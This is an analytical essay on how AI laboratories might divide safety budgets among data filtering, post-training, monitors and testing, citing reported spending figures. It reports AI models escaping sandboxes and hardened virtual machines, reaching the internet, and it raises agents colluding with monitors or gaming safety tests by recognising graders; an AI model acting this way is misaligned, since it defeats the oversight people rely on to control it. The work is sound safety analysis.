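Two safety measures can look independent when tested on saved attacks and still fail together against an attacker who targets both. Something similar happened in Deep Ignorance, where no combination of defences withstood a two-step attack in which each step targeted a different defence.

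A company serving its own model can make it harder for attackers to find a way past its safeguards by hiding which safeguard blocked a request and closing accounts that repeatedly trigger alarms. It can do neither once an attacker has a private copy of the weights, so assuming that safeguards fail independently is riskier for open models than for closed ones.

### A measure that works cheaply needs less money

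Real stages differ in how much each unit of spending reduces risk. Suppose the second stage is ten times as responsive to money as the first, with k = 0.5, while f stays at 0.1 for both. The best division of 100 units gives the second stage about 13.5 and the first 86.5, which leaves a residual risk of 1.1%, compared with 1.7% for an even split. The first nine units should go to the second stage, because each reduces risk more there than it would at the first. By then the second stage catches nearly everything it can, so most of the remaining money should go to the first.

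Data filtering and probes deserve funding first because they provide a large benefit at low cost. Since a small amount of money buys most of that benefit, they soon stop deserving more.

The exact split matters much less than funding every useful stage. In the original example, splitting the money 60 to 40 instead of evenly raises the risk only from 3.0% to 3.2%. That is fortunate, because no laboratory appears to have published estimates of f or k for any real safeguard.

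### A laboratory that serves a closed model

When the developer keeps the weights and sells access through an API, safety measures can work at all four stages. Run-time detection will probably use the most compute, because it has to run on every request. At the reference laboratory, a probe and classifier cost about $50 million a year. The laboratory can't halve that spending, because checking only half the requests would leave the other half unprotected.

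The best division also depends on the subject. Filters seem to work better for biology than for cybersecurity, so it is worth paying experts to improve the labels for biology. For cybersecurity, more of the money should go to classifiers and to checking who the customers are.

Run-time detection does nothing against an attacker who uses a stolen copy of the weights. In the two-stage example, a 10% chance of such an attack would raise the run-time stage's permanent blind spot from 10% to 19%. The best split would shift only slightly, from 50–50 to about 57–43 in favour of the stage that changes the model itself. A laboratory this worried about theft might do better to spend the money on guarding the weights.

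### A laboratory that releases weights

When a model's weights are open, the run-time stages have a 100% miss rate against a determined attacker at any level of spending. In the two-stage example, a laboratory that planned for release would put all 100 units into the other stage and face a risk of 10.6%. One that split its budget evenly and later decided to release the weights would face a risk of 17.4%.

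That leaves the training data and the weights, and most measures applied to the weights don't survive retraining. Refusal training and circuit breaking are still worth their low cost because they stop people who only type requests, but spending much more on them would do little to stop anyone else.

Most of the money should therefore go to filtering, to research on safeguards that survive retraining, and to testing before release. Testing is worth more for a developer that releases its weights than for a closed laboratory, because the developer can't repair copies that other people have downloaded. The tests should include retraining the model and giving it a search tool, since an attacker would try both. Moonshot's published comparison for Kimi K3.1 Pro didn't include either of these tests.

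### A laboratory worried about its own agents

A third laboratory might worry more about the AI agents that write its code and run its experiments than about its customers. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills got out of their sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work.

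Filtering out biothreat material does little against this kind of conduct. The useful measures are post-training, monitors that read what agents write and do, and perhaps pretraining on text about well-behaved AI. OpenAI's monitoring system adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers, roughly 20 times the overhead of Claude's probe and classifier. The percentages have different bases, because OpenAI monitors selected work and Anthropic runs its classifiers on customer traffic.

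Reviewing the alarms takes people as well as compute. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic's real-time monitoring system checked more than a billion decisions by agents in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system reads transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for closer inspection, and people review roughly the 50 most urgent. A more sensitive detector would mostly add to the flagged transcripts that no person reads.

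Correlated failure takes a different form here because the agent itself may be the adversary. A monitor that is a copy of the agent may share its blind spots, and Dung and Mai list collusion between AI systems as a way for such arrangements to fail. A model might also pass both its safety training and its safety tests only because it recognises when a grader is scoring it. This laboratory therefore has a good reason to spend money on probes and on monitors built from different models, and to limit what agents can access however they behave.

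Here is how each laboratory might divide $100 million. The shares are judgements informed by the model, not results calculated from it.

| Millions of dollars | Closed model | Open weights | Own agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering and adding training text | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| Post-training | 15 | 10 | 30 |
| Probes, classifiers and monitors | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Human testers and reviewers | 20 | 30 | 25 |
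| Research into tamper resistance | 5 | 30 | 0 |

The open-weight laboratory's $30 million for training data includes about $20 million to train two mid-sized models, one with the filter and one without. At OpenAI's 20% overhead, $40 million would pay for monitoring $200 million worth of agents' work.

### Where the next dollar should go

Advocates of filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data can argue that the method doesn't depend on recognising attacks. A model that never learned a procedure can't reveal it in response to a clever prompt, whereas a classifier has to make the right decision every time, against people who study its mistakes. The protection also remains if someone steals the weights or the company later publishes them. The main doubt is whether a capable agent can find or work out what the filter removed. Filtering costs so little that a large laboratory may soon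 run out of useful ways to spend money on the computing, so additional funding for this approach would be better spent on expert labels in subjects nobody has filtered yet, or on a large-scale comparison.

The argument for spending on better post-training is that it could prevent harms no one has listed. Filters and classifiers need a specific subject, such as nerve agents, but an agent that works unsupervised for a day can do damage in ways its developer never described. Only training on conduct in general could prevent that damage, and it would do so before the agent acts, whereas a monitor has to catch each act separately. However, Dung and Mai note that companies already have commercial reasons to pay for RLHF, so an extra dollar from the safety budget may add little. They also find that the techniques easiest to add to today's training share almost all their failure conditions. They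 would prefer research on debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, combined with representation engineering. In theory, this pair covers nearly all of the seven conditions, but nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model.

Developers can change run-time detection quickly, so it can respond to attacks that nobody foresaw when the model was trained. They can also use the attacks it logs to improve every other measure. Companies have had skilled people try to defeat run-time detection for thousands of hours, and they can't claim the same for filtering. For closed models, it is the best-supported of the four positions. The probe itself costs almost nothing, so most of any additional money should go to testers who try to evade it and people who read its alarms.

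Supporters of research into tamper resistance argue that it might lower f itself, whereas more spending on existing measures can only bring a stage's miss rate closer to f. In the two-stage example, unlimited money can't bring the risk below 1%, but halving both blind spots would lower that limit to 0.25%. One published success could also protect every later open model, including those from developers with almost no safety budget. Because others would share the benefit, a single company has little incentive to fund the research, and a company that sells only closed models has even less. Nobody knows whether the research can succeed, because attackers rely on the same ability to learn from new text that makes a model useful. Still, an open-weight developer that has already filtered its data has few other uses for more money that could make a large difference.

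The four camps disagree partly because they have different attackers in mind, so a laboratory can resolve part of the dispute by specifying which attacker it wants to defend against. The disagreement over agents is harder to resolve. If capable agents can quickly rebuild missing knowledge, filtering loses much of its value for both open and closed models, but nobody has published an experiment that tests whether they can.

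### What laboratories disclose about safety spending

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and set up a team called Superalignment to do it. Less than a year later the company disbanded the team. Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received the 20% and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1% to 2%.

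In a 2024 letter, OpenAI described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety in general, not to that one team. This reading makes the pledge almost impossible to check, because a company can count much of its ordinary post-training as safety work. The pledge also applied to the compute OpenAI had secured by 2023. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. A fifth of the 2023 amount would therefore be a much smaller share of OpenAI's compute now.

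The most direct figure for 2026 is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). The estimate comes from a snapshot in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also proposes that laboratories publish how they allocate their compute.

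Press reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. IT之家 describes it as the share of AI's work that is safety research, while EconoTimes describes it as the share of all research compute that goes to AI-driven work. Both report the 6% figure.

Anthropic calls the 6% figure conservative because it excludes work that improves both safety and capability, and the compute for safety classifiers, which the company counts separately. Anthropic also warns that safety research generally needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the percentage doesn't measure total effort. A team of 50 people studying small models, for example, might use very little compute.

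If Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on compute and about 60% of that goes to research and training, as in 2025, then 6% of research and training compute costs around $1.4 billion a year. Classifiers that add 1% to its serving costs would cost about $160 million a year. Either amount could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because the 6% comes from a single week and the 60% from a different year.

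OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the 20% overhead for monitoring, which Constantin says the company won't bill to customers. The total cost depends on how much work the monitoring covers. If it covered a tenth of OpenAI's planned compute for 2026, it would cost about $1 billion.

No laboratory appears to have published a breakdown of its safety spending by training data, weights, activations and outputs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes regular disclosures of compute use, checked by an outside auditor, that would provide part of this breakdown. Companies would log every job, sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. The paper illustrates the format with invented figures, in which safeguard classifiers take 4% of compute, research without significant effects on capabilities takes another 4%, and capability research takes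 64%.

Dean and Larsen's categories would also leave out some safety spending. They count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it improves safety too, and they list data filtering as typical capability work. An auditor could therefore misclassify a biothreat filter as capability research. Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could limit errors to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could exceed the entire 4% for classifiers.

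### Claims on the budget outside the four stages

The budget also has to cover outside scrutiny. Anthropic plans to embed independent evaluators from several organisations and give them access to processes, systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. At the $500,000 a year assumed earlier for research staff, ten evaluators would cost $5 million a year, which is little for a company of this size. The time employees spend answering their questions may cost more.

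OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations whose assessors work in a secure environment on the company's premises and talk to its staff: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The rules cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. An audit doesn't lower a miss rate directly, but it can reveal that a laboratory has misjudged its miss rates and is spending money on the wrong safety measures.

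Documentation also uses part of the safety budget. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that laboratories should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The aim is to work towards safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. Much of the labour would go into collecting evidence and investigating incidents.

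A laboratory also has to contain models that haven't finished their safety training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes moving training to offline environments and using the company's strongest models to attack them. Those models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Finding these flaws takes a lot of compute, and engineers then have to fix them.

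Stopping work can cost more than any of these measures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI hasn't put a price on the pause. Its planned compute spending comes to about $137 million a day, so if the paused work would have used a tenth of that, leaving those chips idle for 11 days would have wasted about $150 million, three times the reference laboratory's annual bill for a probe and classifier.

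During a pause, a lab can use the chips for other models. OpenAI restricted work on Astra, a model it was developing, in August. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59.2% over the following week, while the allocation to other classes rose by 17.2%. The main cost of a pause may therefore be the delay to a product, which could still be very expensive.

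These claims raise the question of whether the safety budget should stay fixed. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research, and considers whether customers or capability research should give up compute when safety needs more. Taking it from capability research delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. Taking it from customers doesn't cause this delay. Customers should give up the compute when finishing the next generation of models would greatly improve the service they get. Otherwise, capability research should give up some as well.

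In Gan's baseline, spending the customers' contribution early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% for someone who starts out less worried. Cutting capability research as well lowers either figure by at most one more percentage point. These numbers follow from the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts. Gan also finds that promising a constant share before anyone knows which safety methods will work has little downside, unless the safety work itself speeds up capabilities. This lends some support to pledges like OpenAI's 20%, provided outsiders can check whether the company keeps them.
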